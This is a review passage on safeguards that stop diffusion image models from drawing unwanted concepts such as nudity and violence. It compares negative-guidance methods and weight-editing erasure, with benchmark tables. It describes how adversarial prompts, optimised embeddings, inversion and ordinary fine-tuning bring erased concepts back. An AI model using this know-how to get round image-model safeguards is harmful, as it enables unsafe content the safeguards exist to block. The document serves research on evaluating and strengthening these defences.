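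Stronger guidance doesn't help, because it multiplies a difference that is close to zero. When Jain and colleagues raised the guidance strength *s* from 7.5 to 20, the average share of images containing nudity across three adversarial sets rose from 27% to 50%.

Their repair replaces the first term with the prediction for an empty prompt:

*ε̂* = *ε*(empty) + *s* · (*ε*(positive) − *ε*(negative))

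If the bracket is zero, the program now continues as if there were no prompt, so the remaining push of 1 in the glasses example falls to 0. But the new formula in effect subtracts the unwanted concept one more time at every step, so if the prompt doesn't call for glasses, the push of −7 becomes −8.

An adversarial prompt can still influence the picture through whatever difference remains in the bracket. Jain and colleagues therefore add a steering step that makes the two predictions more alike. It adjusts the noisy picture *x* to reduce a loss *L*:

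*x* ← *x* − *λ* ∇*L*, where *L* = −exp(−*δ*² / 2*σ*²)

Here *δ* is the distance between the positive and negative predictions, and ∇*L* is the direction in which *L* rises fastest. Moving in the opposite direction shrinks *δ* and brings the picture closer to what the model would draw without a prompt. The exponential also scales the adjustment. With *σ* = 1, it equals 0.61 at a distance of 1 but only 0.01 at a distance of 3, so the step has little effect unless the predictions are already similar. Jain and colleagues call the step "localized" for this reason, although it doesn't target a particular region of the picture.

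The table shows average nudity rates over the three adversarial sets, each with 95 prompts:

| Method | Images with nudity | FID |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 88.8% | 16.7 |
| Ordinary negative prompt | 27.0% | 18.3 |
| Ordinary negative prompt with steering | 11.7% | 18.5 |
| Empty-prompt formula | 8.8% | 18.6 |
| Empty-prompt formula with steering | 1.8% | 17.4 |

On the real-world I2P prompts, where there was less room for improvement, the full method reduced the nudity rate from 0.74% to 0.45%. It was much less effective against violence. On adversarial prompts, a detector flagged 95% of images generated with the ordinary negative prompt and 50% of those generated with the repair. On FLUX.1-dev, the method cut the number of I2P images flagged for nudity from 605 to 10. Generating an image on Stable Diffusion 1.4 took 14.3 seconds instead of 5.5, mostly because of the steering.

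Judging by the FID figures, the safeguard hardly affects ordinary pictures, but Jain and colleagues found a larger effect in another test. They used prompts such as "Image of a golf ball" for ten kinds of object, suppressed one kind at a time and checked whether a classifier still recognised the other nine. It recognised 78% of them with no negative prompt, 57% with an ordinary one and 56% with the repair. A negative prompt can therefore do considerable damage to a picture even when the unwanted object wouldn't have appeared in it, as the push of −7 in the invented example would suggest.

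### Estimating whether the concept is present

Koulischer and colleagues argue that a fixed negative prompt steers the model towards the wrong pictures. It favours each picture *x* in proportion to *P*(*x*) / *P*(*c* | *x*)^*λ*, where *P*(*c* | *x*) is the probability that the picture contains the unwanted concept *c*. If *λ* = 1 and two pictures have the same *P*(*x*), one with a 0.01% chance of containing the concept is favoured a hundred times more than one with a 1% chance, although both almost certainly lack it.

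They propose *P*(*x*) · (1 − *P*(*c* | *x*)) instead. The same fall then changes the second factor only from 0.99 to 0.9999. Taking the slope of the logarithm, as in the derivation of ordinary guidance, leads to their method, Dynamic Negative Guidance. For text prompts they use

*ε̂* = *ε*(positive) − *λ*₀ · *p* / (1 − *p*) · (*ε*(negative) − *ε*(positive))

where *p* is the current estimate of the probability that the concept is present. The factor *p* / (1 − *p*) is about 0.01 when *p* is 1%, 1 when it is 50% and 9 when it is 90%.

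The program starts with a low *p*, 1% in the tests with text prompts. At each step, the positive and negative predictions each imply an expected next picture. The program compares both with the actual next picture and updates *p*:

log *p*(new) = log *p*(old) − (*D*² (negative) − *D*² (positive)) / 2*σ*²

Here *D* is the distance from the expected picture to the actual one, and *σ*² is the variance of the noise at that step. If the negative prediction was closer to the actual picture, *p* rises and the push grows.

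Koulischer and colleagues first tested their method by removing one class at a time from models that generate handwritten digits or small photographs. When almost none of the unwanted class remained, the method preserved quality and variety better than a fixed negative prompt or Safe Latent Diffusion. They did not test it on unsafe images.

The researchers then tried five ordinary prompts on Stable Diffusion 2, including one for a British breakfast. The negative prompt was either related ("Egg, sausage") or unrelated ("The view of a skyline"). A fixed negative prompt changed the pictures about equally in both cases, while the dynamic version changed them less when the negative prompt was unrelated. However, the researchers tuned the settings separately for each prompt and did not measure how often the eggs and sausages disappeared.

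### Concept Removal Guidance

Choi and colleagues criticise the factor *p* / (1 − *p*) because small changes in *p* alter it greatly when *p* is close to 1. If the estimate rises from 0.98 to 0.99, the push roughly doubles, from 49 to 99 times *λ*₀, so programs have to cap *p*. The opposite problem is also common with text prompts. "Everything except nudity" is not a well-defined class, and *p* may stay too low to produce a useful push. In Choi and colleagues' tests, the method did little until they amplified the changes in *p*, which often left ordinary images blurred or oversaturated.

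Their own method, Concept Removal Guidance, replaces the probability with a score. At each step, the program computes

‖*ε*(positive) − *ε*(empty)‖² − ‖*ε*(positive) − *ε*(negative)‖²

The result is high if the prediction under the user's prompt is far from the empty prediction and close to the negative one. A weighted sum of these values over the steps so far gives the total score *C*. The current step has an extra weight, set by *k*, because it also provides a guess at the finished picture. If *C* is at or below a threshold *τ*, the program leaves the prediction unchanged. Otherwise it uses

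*ε̂* = *ε*(positive) − *λ*₀ · (*C* − *τ*) / (*k* · ‖*Δ*‖²) · *Δ*, where *Δ* = *ε*(negative) − *ε*(empty)

With *λ*₀ = 1, the change is the smallest that brings the score down to the threshold. Choi and colleagues used *λ*₀ = 1.8 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 because a larger value blocked more adversarial prompts.

The glasses example shows how this differs from a fixed negative prompt. For simplicity, the threshold here is 0, and the calculation ignores earlier steps and the amplification from ordinary guidance. If the positive and negative predictions are both 1 and the empty one is 0, the smallest sufficient change reduces the push from 1 to 0.5. With *λ*₀ = 1.8, the push falls to 0.1. If the positive prediction is 0 instead, the score is negative and the program changes nothing.

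Choi and colleagues compared the methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using only adversarial prompts to measure unsafe images. The violence column averages three sets:

| Method | Nudity, P4D | Nudity, MMA-Diffusion | Violence | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 85.4% | 94.9% | 97.6% | – |
| Ordinary negative prompt | 33.8% | 45.3% | 71.1% | 51.7 |
| Jain and colleagues | 29.1% | 49.0% | 61.7% | 57.1 |
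| Dynamic Negative Guidance | 22.5% | 13.9% | 38.1% | 56.0 |
| Concept Removal Guidance | 2.6% | 16.4% | 27.6% | 36.1 |

The FID column is for the nudity safeguard. It compares pictures made with the safeguard on for 1,000 ordinary captions with those the unprotected model made. This FID measures how much the safeguard changes ordinary pictures, so it isn't comparable with Jain and colleagues' FID. Concept Removal Guidance changed the pictures least, and its pictures matched their captions about as well as the unprotected model's did.

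The ranking depends on the set-up. Jain and colleagues' method let through nudity on 4% of P4D prompts in their own tests but 29% in Choi and colleagues' tests, even though the latter used a higher detector threshold, which should flag fewer images. When Choi and colleagues changed only the sampling procedure, the rate fell to 14%. They also used their own variant of Dynamic Negative Guidance, and a stronger setting of it cut nudity on the MMA-Diffusion prompts to 7.9%, half the rate of Concept Removal Guidance, but changed ordinary pictures much more, with an FID of 57.3 against 36.1.

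Concept Removal Guidance also worked on SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3, where the nudity rate on P4D prompts fell to 6.0%, compared with 20.5% and 13.9% for an ordinary negative prompt. Each model needed its own settings. The safeguard covers only the content named in the negative prompt. When that was nudity alone, adversarial prompts for violence still succeeded about 89% of the time.

### Models that sample in a few steps

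All these methods need separate predictions for the positive and negative prompts, which many fast models no longer make. Developers usually make such a model by distillation, training it to produce in one to eight steps what a slower model produces in dozens. They may distil the guidance too, so that the network's prediction already includes it. The program then runs the network once per step, with only the positive prompt, so a negative prompt has no effect.

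Restoring the subtraction doubles the running time and exaggerates a prediction that already includes guidance. The positive and negative predictions may also be too far apart, as Ko and colleagues suggested for FLUX-schnell. Subtracting one from the other can then produce a mixture of two pictures. In an example from *VSF*, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo made a winter landscape in four steps with "lake" as the negative prompt, but the lake remained and the trees became oversaturated.

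The method in *VSF*, value sign flip, works inside the attention mechanism instead. Each part of the picture has a query, and each token of the prompt has a key and a value. Comparing the query with the keys determines how much of each token's value that part of the picture receives. Value sign flip puts the tokens of both prompts in one list and reverses the values of the negative ones:

output = softmax(*Q* · [*K*⁺, *K*⁻]ᵀ / √*d*) · [*V*⁺, −*αV*⁻]

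*Q*, *K* and *V* are the queries, keys and values, and *d* is the length of each key. The plus and minus signs mark the positive and negative prompts. Softmax turns the comparisons between queries and keys into weights that add up to 1. The negative keys keep their sign, so the parts of the picture that most resemble the unwanted thing still give it the most weight. Suppose *α* is 2 and the negative prompt is "umbrella". A spot where an umbrella is forming might give that word a weight of 0.4, which subtracts 0.8 times the word's value, while a patch of pavement with a weight of 0.02 subtracts only 0.04 times that value.

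In some newer models, including Stable Diffusion 3.5, picture and text tokens attend to each other in a single list, so the reversed values could also distort the text tokens. To prevent this, the program keeps an unreversed copy of the negative tokens and allows only the picture tokens to attend to the reversed ones.

*VSF* tests the method on 200 pairs of prompts, with two images for each. The prompts are ordinary but difficult, because the unwanted thing is often an essential part of the object, such as the wheels of a bicycle. A vision-language model judged the images:

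| Method | Unwanted thing absent | Main request followed | Quality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No negative prompt | 19.5% | 99.0% | 0.97 |
| Normalized Attention Guidance, strong setting | 32.0% | 97.5% | 0.90 |
| NASA | 38.0% | 97.0% | 0.87 |
| Value sign flip, quality setting | 42.0% | 98.0% | 0.99 |
| Value sign flip, strong setting | 54.5% | 87.0% | 0.95 |
| Slower model, ordinary negative prompt | 30.0% | 100% | 0.96 |

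Normalized Attention Guidance and NASA compute attention separately for the positive and negative prompts, then combine the results with a fixed strength. Value sign flip removed the unwanted thing more often than either, but even its strong setting failed in 45% of images. Generating a picture and then editing it succeeded in 48.8% of cases but took 55 seconds instead of 3. When people checked 20 images per method, the unwanted thing was absent from 55% of those made with value sign flip's quality setting and 25% of those made with Normalized Attention Guidance. These experiments used no adversarial prompts and did not measure unsafe content, so we can't tell from them whether value sign flip would work as a safeguard.

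### Pushing only when the concept appears

Most of these repairs are designed to push the image away from the unwanted concept only while that concept is forming. Dynamic Negative Guidance and Concept Removal Guidance vary the strength of the push from step to step but apply it evenly across the picture. Safe Latent Diffusion and value sign flip also vary it between parts of the picture. Jain and colleagues' method restricts only the steering step and keeps subtracting throughout, which may be why it damaged pictures of unrelated objects as much as an ordinary negative prompt did.

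Choi and colleagues' tests of the threshold are the best evidence that restricting the push protects ordinary pictures. When they lowered *τ* from 45 to 0, the push switched on more readily, and nudity on the MMA-Diffusion prompts fell from 21.4% to 7.9%. But the push also interfered more with ordinary pictures, raising FID from 31.2 to 52.1, about the same as with a fixed negative prompt.

Negative guidance that depends on detecting the unwanted concept also fails when the detection fails. The sampling program has no independent detector and relies on the image model's own response to the words in the negative prompt. When Choi and colleagues replaced the words they had chosen for that prompt with eight generated by a language model, the nudity rate on the MMA-Diffusion prompts rose from 16.4% to 27.1%. The safeguards are also part of the sampling program, so anyone who runs an open model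 on their own computer can leave them out.

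## Erasing a concept from an image model's weights

To prevent users from leaving out a safeguard, some developers edit the model's weights so that it stops drawing a concept even when a user asks for it by name. This works well on ordinary requests, but researchers can often bring the concept back with an unusual input. The methods that best resist such inputs also do the most damage to unrelated pictures.

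Once the concept is erased, the user's prompt doesn't need to prohibit it, so the prompt contains no unwanted word that could prime the model. The obvious baseline is the unedited model given the same prompt.

### Negative guidance as a training target

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, introduced Erased Stable Diffusion, or ESD, which needs only the concept's name and no example pictures. The edited model should favour each picture *x* in proportion to

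*P*(*x*) / *P*(*c* | *x*)^*η*

where *c* is the concept and *η* sets the strength. This is the expression that Koulischer and colleagues give for a fixed negative prompt. The same steps as in the derivation of ordinary guidance turn it into a target for training:

target = *ε*₀(*x*, empty) − *η* · [*ε*₀(*x*, *c*) − *ε*₀(*x*, empty)]

Here *ε*₀ is the estimate from a frozen copy of the original model. Training minimises the squared difference between this target and the edited model's own estimate, a loss that *FlowErase-RL* (2026) sets out as

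loss = average of ‖*ε*(*x*, *c*) − target‖²

The target can also be written as (1 + *η*) · *ε*₀(*x*, empty) − *η* · *ε*₀(*x*, *c*). This is the negative-prompt formula with an empty main prompt, the concept *c* as the negative prompt and a guidance strength of *η*. The edited model therefore learns to respond to "glasses" as the original would to an empty prompt with "glasses" as the negative prompt.

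As in the earlier example with one number, suppose the original model's push towards glasses is 1 for the prompt "glasses" and 0 for an empty prompt. With *η* = 1, the target is −1. If a user then asks the edited model for glasses with the usual guidance (*w* = 7), the guidance amplifies the push away from glasses to 8 × (−1) − 7 × 0 = −8. An ordinary negative prompt would have left a push of 1, because the main prompt still included glasses.

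Each of the 1,000 training steps starts with a partly finished picture that the edited model has drawn for the concept's name. The frozen copy estimates the noise in the picture twice, once with the name and once with an empty prompt, and the program combines the two estimates into the target. The program then adjusts the edited model's weights slightly to bring that model's noise estimate closer to the target.

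Developers can choose which weights to adjust. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters the image network, so its effect depends mostly on the prompt naming the concept. ESD-u changes the other layers and affects the concept more broadly. Erasing Van Gogh's style with ESD-u also removed aspects of it from pictures in other painters' styles. The researchers recommend ESD-x for styles and ESD-u for nudity, which can appear even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

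In a test of ESD-x, 13 people saw five real works by an artist and one more image, then rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the same artist had made it. Other real works by the artist averaged 3.85. Imitations averaged 3.21 with the unedited model, 2.22 with the artist's name as a negative prompt, and 1.12 with ESD-x. The negative prompt may have done worse than ESD-x because the main prompt also named the artist, as in the calculation above.

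On the I2P prompts, ESD-u cut the number of images with exposed body parts from 796 to 134. Stable Diffusion 2.0, trained on data with explicit images filtered out, still produced 417. With *η* = 1, ESD-u removed 83% of the nudity and lowered a classifier's accuracy on pictures of ordinary objects by 7%. Raising *η* to 10 removed 92% of the nudity but lowered accuracy by 34%.

*Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion* (2024) suggests that using negative guidance as the target limits ESD, since other methods that rely on negative guidance also struggled to reduce nudity beyond a certain point.

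### Redirecting the concept's name

*Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) introduced UCE, a method that edits the weights without training. In each cross-attention layer, it changes the two matrices that turn a token's text embedding into a key and a value. To erase "Van Gogh", UCE looks for new matrices that give his name the outputs that the old ones gave for another text, such as "art" or an empty prompt.

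The new matrix should leave other concepts alone, so UCE minimises

Σ ‖*W* *c*ᵢ − *W*₀ *c*ᵢ\*‖² + Σ ‖*W* *c*ⱼ − *W*₀ *c*ⱼ‖²

*W*₀ is the old matrix. The first sum covers the concepts to erase, each with its replacement *c*ᵢ\*, and the second covers the concepts to preserve. This is a least-squares problem, as in fitting a line to points, and has an exact solution:

*W* = (Σ *W*₀ *c*ᵢ\* *c*ᵢᵀ + Σ *W*₀ *c*ⱼ *c*ⱼᵀ) · (Σ *c*ᵢ *c*ᵢᵀ + Σ *c*ⱼ *c*ⱼᵀ)⁻¹

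Computing it takes less than a minute.

An invented example shows what can go wrong. Suppose embeddings have only two numbers, and the layer's single output controls how much the brushstrokes swirl. The old matrix is (1, 0), so the output is just the first number. The new matrix has to give 0 for Van Gogh and leave Monet unchanged, which makes it (0, 0.75):

| Painter | Embedding | Old output | New output |
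|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh (erased) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Monet (preserved) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Munch (not listed) | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0.45 |

Van Gogh and Monet come out exactly as intended, but Munch changes too because nobody put him on the list.

In practice, UCE did better than ESD-u at erasing objects, even without a list of concepts to preserve. The researchers erased one of ten kinds of object at a time, generated 500 pictures of each kind and had a classifier identify them:

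| | Unedited model | ESD-u | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erased object, average | 78.2% | 12.6% | 2.6% |
| Other objects, average | 78.2% | 63.2% | 79.8% |
| Church, when erased | 73.8% | 54.2% | 8.4% |
| Other objects, when French horn was erased | 75.8% | 49.4% | 77.0% |

ESD-u worked on most of the objects, but in some cases it removed only distinctive details, such as the crosses on churches.

Erasing many concepts eventually damages the model. In tests with 1,000 artists, the researchers erased some and put the rest on the list to preserve. Erasing 100 artists barely changed image quality on ordinary captions (FID was 15.1, against 14.5 for the unedited model). Erasing 500 raised FID to 72.4, and the images matched their captions much less well. *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (2026) proposes erasing related concepts as a group, such as jays, macaws and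 bald eagles under "bird", so that the number of separate edits grows more slowly.

### Avoidance and destruction

If someone asks an erased model for a dog, it usually generates a good picture of something else. Models also do this when given a meaningless prompt, such as "asdf hjasfk", so the erasure may only have disconnected the word "dog" from dogs, without removing the model's ability to generate them.

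Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, call this guidance-based avoidance. The prompt no longer steers the model to the concept, but the model could still draw it if something else steered it there. In destruction-based removal, pictures of the concept become unlikely whatever the input. The prompt still steers the model towards a dog, but the model can't draw one well, so it draws something similar instead.

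Lu and colleagues tested seven methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ten objects and three artistic styles, erasing one concept at a time. Besides UCE and both versions of ESD, they tried:

- gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training on pictures of the concept, so that the model gets worse at them;
- task vectors, which train a copy of the model to draw the concept more readily and then move the original's weights in the opposite direction;
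- RECE, which repeats closed-form edits to remove embeddings that would still produce the concept;
- STEREO, which searches for adversarial prompts that bring the concept back and trains the model to resist them.

They first used plain prompts that named the concept. Then they replaced the name with an optimised text embedding, which a program had fitted to pictures of the concept. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concept, and how often it recognised other concepts that the model was supposed to keep:

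| Method | Erased concept, plain prompt | Erased concept, optimised embedding | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 70.4% |
| Task vectors | 2.2% | 6.2% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 52.2% |

The seven methods look almost equally good with plain prompts, but UCE and ESD-x lose most of their effect with optimised embeddings, as one would expect from avoidance. Both mainly change how the image network processes the prompt. In the invented UCE example, the new matrix outputs 1 for the embedding (0, 1.33), exactly what it output for "Van Gogh" before the edit. A real model has many such matrices, and one embedding is unlikely to restore all their original outputs exactly, but an approximate match may be enough.

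The last column has no figure for the unedited model, but in another test the classifier recognised that model's pictures of the same concepts 78% of the time. Compared with that rough baseline, UCE does little damage to unrelated concepts, while STEREO and gradient ascent reduce accuracy by about a third.

This damage complicates the comparison, because a model that draws everything badly will also draw the erased concept badly. The damage can't explain the whole difference, since STEREO lowers accuracy on unrelated concepts by about a third but leaves the erased concept recognisable in only 6% of pictures. More robust erasure also doesn't always do much more damage to other concepts. ESD-u preserves unrelated concepts almost as well as ESD-x but is only about half as vulnerable to optimised embeddings.

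A second kind of search, for adversarial prompts, recovered the erased concept less often from most models, with rates from 3.7% for STEREO to 26.8% for UCE. RECE's rate was 7.2%, much lower than with optimised embeddings. The difference matters when a company decides how to release a model, because users of an online service can usually submit only text, while anyone with the weights can also supply an embedding.

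ESD's developers wrote that nobody could circumvent the method, even with access to the weights. Lu and colleagues note that a 2023 study had already used learned embeddings to bring back concepts that several methods had supposedly erased.

### Finishing a half-finished picture

STEREO's training may give it an advantage in these tests, because it involves a similar search for inputs that bring the concept back. Lu and colleagues therefore also tried probes that don't search for an unusual prompt. In one of them, the original model begins a picture of the concept and the erased model finishes it. The table shows how often the classifier recognised the concept when the original model had done the first 5 or 10 of 50 steps:

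| Method | After 5 steps | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 78.0% | 78.0% |
| UCE | 42.7% | 62.1% |
| ESD-x | 37.8% | 54.8% |
| RECE | 36.5% | 45.4% |
| ESD-u | 32.5% | 36.9% |
| STEREO | 3.2% | 21.2% |
| Task vectors | 2.4% | 6.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 1.1% | 3.2% |

STEREO still did better than ESD or UCE, but its leak rate rose from 3.2% to 21.2% with five more steps from the original model. Task vectors had matched STEREO on optimised embeddings but leaked much less on this test, and they also preserved unrelated concepts better. By this probe, STEREO had made the concept harder to reach from a prompt but left the model some ability to draw it.

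The original model contributes part of the result, since a picture's rough structure forms early. A church that is recognisable at the end may have got its outline during the first ten steps. That makes the absolute rates hard to interpret, but the differences between methods are still informative because the original model ran those steps for all of them.

Two of the other probes are less convincing. In one, the erased model had to fill in a white square in the middle of a picture of the concept. The classifier recognised the concept in 62 to 69% of the results, depending on the method, but the square covered only about a fifth of the picture and the classifier was given the whole picture. A more useful measure, taken on the filled-in part alone, showed the weakest resemblance to the concept for STEREO and the strongest for UCE and ESD-x.

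In the other probe, Lu and colleagues added extra random noise at each step, generated 24 versions of each picture and kept the one that CLIP rated closest to the concept. For ESD-u, this raised recognition from 1.0% to 27.7%. Choosing the best of 24 could account for most of that increase. If each version had a 1% chance of showing the concept, at least one would show it in about 21% of cases, assuming the versions were independent, which they are not fully. Showing that the extra noise had any effect would require a control that picks the best of 24 pictures made without it.

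Lu and colleagues also looked at what the models drew in place of the concept as they strengthened the edit. Models edited with gradient ascent or task vectors tended to settle on one substitute, while those edited with ESD drew varied pictures. This fits the distinction between destruction and avoidance, although the researchers acknowledge that the distinction is not absolute and that an avoidance method can also produce consistent substitutes.

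### Whether complete erasure is possible

In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024) searched for starting noise, rather than prompts, that would make a model produce an erased concept. They used inversion, which works backwards from a finished picture to noise that reproduces it. They reasoned that if a model had truly lost the concept of a church, no ordinary-looking noise should lead to a good picture of one.

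They tested nine erasure methods, including ESD and UCE, on up to six concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Given the right starting noise, every edited model could reproduce pictures of the supposedly erased concept. These starting noises were also fairly ordinary. The researchers measured how far the noises' likelihoods were from those of random noise, and divided this by the same distance for ordinary photographs. A ratio of 1 would mean that the erased concept was no harder to reach than an ordinary photograph. The highest ratio was 2.49, for parachutes and ESD, and many of the others were close to the unedited model's. For each picture in a smaller set, they also found at least ten quite different starting noises. They conclude that completely erasing a concept may be intractable.

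It is debatable whether this shows that the models still contain the concept, because much of the information that seems to come from the models could be in the starting noise. The noise consists of 16,384 numbers, as many as the compressed picture itself, and the program found it by working backwards from that picture.

The researchers' test supports this objection. They cut a picture of a church into small squares, shuffled them, and used inversion to find a starting noise for the shuffled picture. They then had a model that had supposedly lost churches reproduce the picture from that noise. After they put the squares back in order, CLIP's similarity score for the word "church" was only 10% lower than for the original picture, although a classifier's score had fallen from 0.99 to about 0.0001. The model had surely never learned that arrangement of squares, yet inversion could make it draw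 something close to the shuffled picture.

Rusanovsky and colleagues reply that inversion worked noticeably worse on the scrambled picture, giving a poor reproduction and less likely starting noise. The noise's negative log-likelihood, which is higher for less likely noise, was about 23,890, compared with 23,050 for the intact church. Random noise of this size would average about 23,250 and rarely differ from that by more than 200, so only the scrambled picture needed a very unusual starting point.

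So the method can distinguish a natural picture from a jumble, but it may not be able to distinguish a model that has learned churches from one that has learned only stone walls, windows and sky. A good control would be a model trained from scratch without any images of churches. If inversion could make that model reproduce a church too, success with an erased model would be little evidence of what the erasure had left behind.

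Whether a concept has been erased depends on what "erased" means. Rusanovsky and colleagues count anything a model can generate as memory, whether or not it comes from the training pictures. By that definition, complete erasure may be impossible in any model that is good at drawing natural scenes. A developer who wants to publish a model may care more about how easily someone can get new pictures of the concept. Inversion is little help in judging this, because it starts from a picture the person already has. An optimised embedding is stronger evidence that the model retains the concept. It contains far fewer numbers than the starting noise and works with many different starting noises, so the model has to supply most of the picture.

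### Damage to related concepts

An average over unrelated concepts can hide damage to things that resemble the target. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Text Prompts*, measured this by erasing guns and tench, a kind of fish, from Stable Diffusion and checking whether similar things survived. The first column shows how often an adversarial attack still produced a gun, and the others are preservation scores:

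| Method | Gun recovered by attack | Camera, after erasing guns | Umbrella, after erasing guns | Goldfish, after erasing tench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | – | 92.5% | 96.3% | 98.2% |
| ESD | 20% | 68.3% | 92.6% | 75.9% |
| UCE | 36% | 87.3% | 94.4% | 59.6% |
| Co-Erasing | 10% | 39.7% | 55.6% | 48.2% |
| Li and colleagues' method | 2% | 92.1% | 96.3% | 96.3% |

ESD and UCE hardly affected pictures of umbrellas, but erasing tench considerably damaged pictures of goldfish. Co-Erasing, which uses example pictures as well as the concept's name, resisted the attack better than ESD and UCE but lost more than half of its pictures of cameras. Li and colleagues suggest that such methods also suppress visual features that the target happens to share with other things.

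Their own method trains on a negatively guided target much like ESD's. A language model first writes many descriptions of the concept, and training uses mixtures of them. The method also compares example pictures at several scales to separate the features that make something a gun from those that guns share with cameras. The results are impressive, but the researchers designed the preservation test themselves, and other groups have yet to repeat it.

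Results on side effects also vary a lot between benchmarks. UCE left other objects intact in its developers' experiments, but did much worse on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 60 painting styles and 20 kinds of object. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (Lee, Kim and Hwang, 2026) reports that after UCE had erased one object, a classifier recognised the others in only 39% of cases. The figure was 56% for ESD and about 98% for HiRM, the paper's own method. HiRM changes only the first block of the text encoder, training it so that the encoder's final output for the concept moves towards something else, such as a broader category or a random direction.

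Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues (2026), in *eval-unlearn*, try to make such results comparable by providing a public leaderboard and a program that tests twelve methods on nine measures. Xue, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents*, argue that any fixed set of tests can make erasure look more robust than it is. They use language models to devise new tests for each edited model.

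### Newer models than Stable Diffusion 1.4

Mansi and colleagues' program still runs all twelve methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 or a close variant of it, and most of the other evidence comes from the same old model. It may not carry over. Lee and colleagues tested nudity erasure on both Stable Diffusion 1.4 and FLUX.1-dev. The table shows how often one set of adversarial prompts still produced nudity:

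| Method | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8% | 88.4% |
| ESD | 79.0% | 41.1% |
| UCE | 6.3% | 65.3% |
| HiRM, random direction | 0.0% | 37.9% |

UCE was far better than ESD on the older model but clearly worse on FLUX, likely in part because FLUX lacks the separate cross-attention layers that UCE was designed to edit. FLUX also processes the prompt with a second text encoder, which HiRM leaves unchanged. This may be why HiRM leaks more on FLUX. When Lee and colleagues combined HiRM with ESD, the rate on FLUX fell to 12.6%, with almost no change in how well ordinary pictures matched their captions.

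However, combining edits can make a model less accurate on what it is supposed to keep. Lee and colleagues took an image network from which another method had erased 50 celebrities and paired it with a text encoder from which HiRM had erased nudity. The celebrities stayed erased and nudity remained rare under attack, but the model's accuracy on the people it was supposed to keep fell from 88% to 79%.

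ESD must be changed to work on a model like FLUX, which predicts a direction of movement between noise and picture instead of the noise alone. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes a version that applies negative guidance to that prediction and penalises attention to the concept's name.

Unlike a negative prompt, an edit to the weights needs no second prediction at each step, which is an advantage in fast models. In *Concept Acupuncturist*, Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026) measured how much safeguards that act during sampling slow down SDXL-Turbo, which can make a picture in a single step. One such safeguard, Jain and colleagues' method, more than doubled the time per picture, while an edited model takes no longer than the original.

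Xiahou and colleagues' own method uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations into separate features, many of which correspond to recognisable things. They find the cross-attention block most closely associated with the concept, suppress the relevant features in its output, and train the block to produce the corrected output without that suppression step. Across four concepts on SDXL-Turbo, this erased the target concept an average of 36 percentage points more often than the best existing method. They also report improvements on the full SDXL and Stable Diffusion 1.4.

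Their security assumptions cover people who download the edited model, remove any external filters and try to make it generate the concept. Under these assumptions, the developer isn't responsible for what happens if someone then changes the weights, although further training can also bring an erased concept back.

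## Erased concepts that return after ordinary fine-tuning

Training a model on something unrelated can bring back a concept that was erased from it, even when nobody is trying to do so. For example, someone might download the model and train it a little further to draw their dog or their company's products. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) call this concept resurgence. It happened with most of the methods they tested, though hardly at all with UCE, which redirects a concept's name without any training.

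Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a small set of new examples. With a low-rank adapter (LoRA), the original weights stay fixed and training adjusts only two narrow matrices. The program adds their product to one of the model's large weight matrices. Adapting a matrix of a million weights this way might take only 8,000 new numbers.

### Other celebrities bring back the erased ones

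Suriyakumar and colleagues erased concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with seven methods. Besides ESD and UCE, they used MACE, which combines a direct edit with some training, and four others that rely on training alone. They erased 100 celebrities at once in one test, and automobiles, ships and birds in another. They also erased Iron Man and several kinds of unsafe content.

They then fine-tuned each model for 1,000 steps on data without the erased concept. For the celebrities, the data were 250 generated images of ten other famous people, such as George Takei and Kate Upton. For the objects, they included images of trout, roses and lobsters. Most models got LoRA adapters, but UCE got full fine-tuning because adapters had brought nothing back. To measure resurgence, the researchers asked for the erased concepts before and after fine-tuning and counted how often a classifier recognised them:

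| Method | Celebrities, before | Celebrities, after | Objects, before | Objects, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% | 95.0% | 19.2% | 99.0% |
| SDD | 55.6% | 96.5% | 0.0% | 35.5% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% | 69.3% | 0.2% | 99.5% |
| SHS | 7.5% | 89.3% | 39.9% | 99.9% |
| SalUn | 36.3% | 93.9% | 83.1% | 91.3% |
| MACE | 4.2% | 39.1% | 4.5% | 3.3% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 3.0% |

The edited models must still have contained most of what they needed to draw the erased celebrities, because pictures of ten people can't teach a model what a hundred others look like.

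A small rise is reassuring only if the erasure worked to begin with. SalUn's model still drew most of the erased objects before fine-tuning. UCE's rate for unsafe content rose only from 65% to 67%, but a rate of 65% means the erasure had already failed. The fine-tuning data were also of the same general kind as the erased concept, so these experiments don't show whether fine-tuning on unrelated images, such as pictures of trout, would bring back erased celebrities.

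Erased concepts can return after much less fine-tuning. After MACE had erased ten celebrities, their recognition rate was 16% following 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on only 50 images, and 12% following 20 steps on 250 images. The paper's text doesn't give the rate before fine-tuning, but MACE's 4% in the larger celebrity test suggests it was low.

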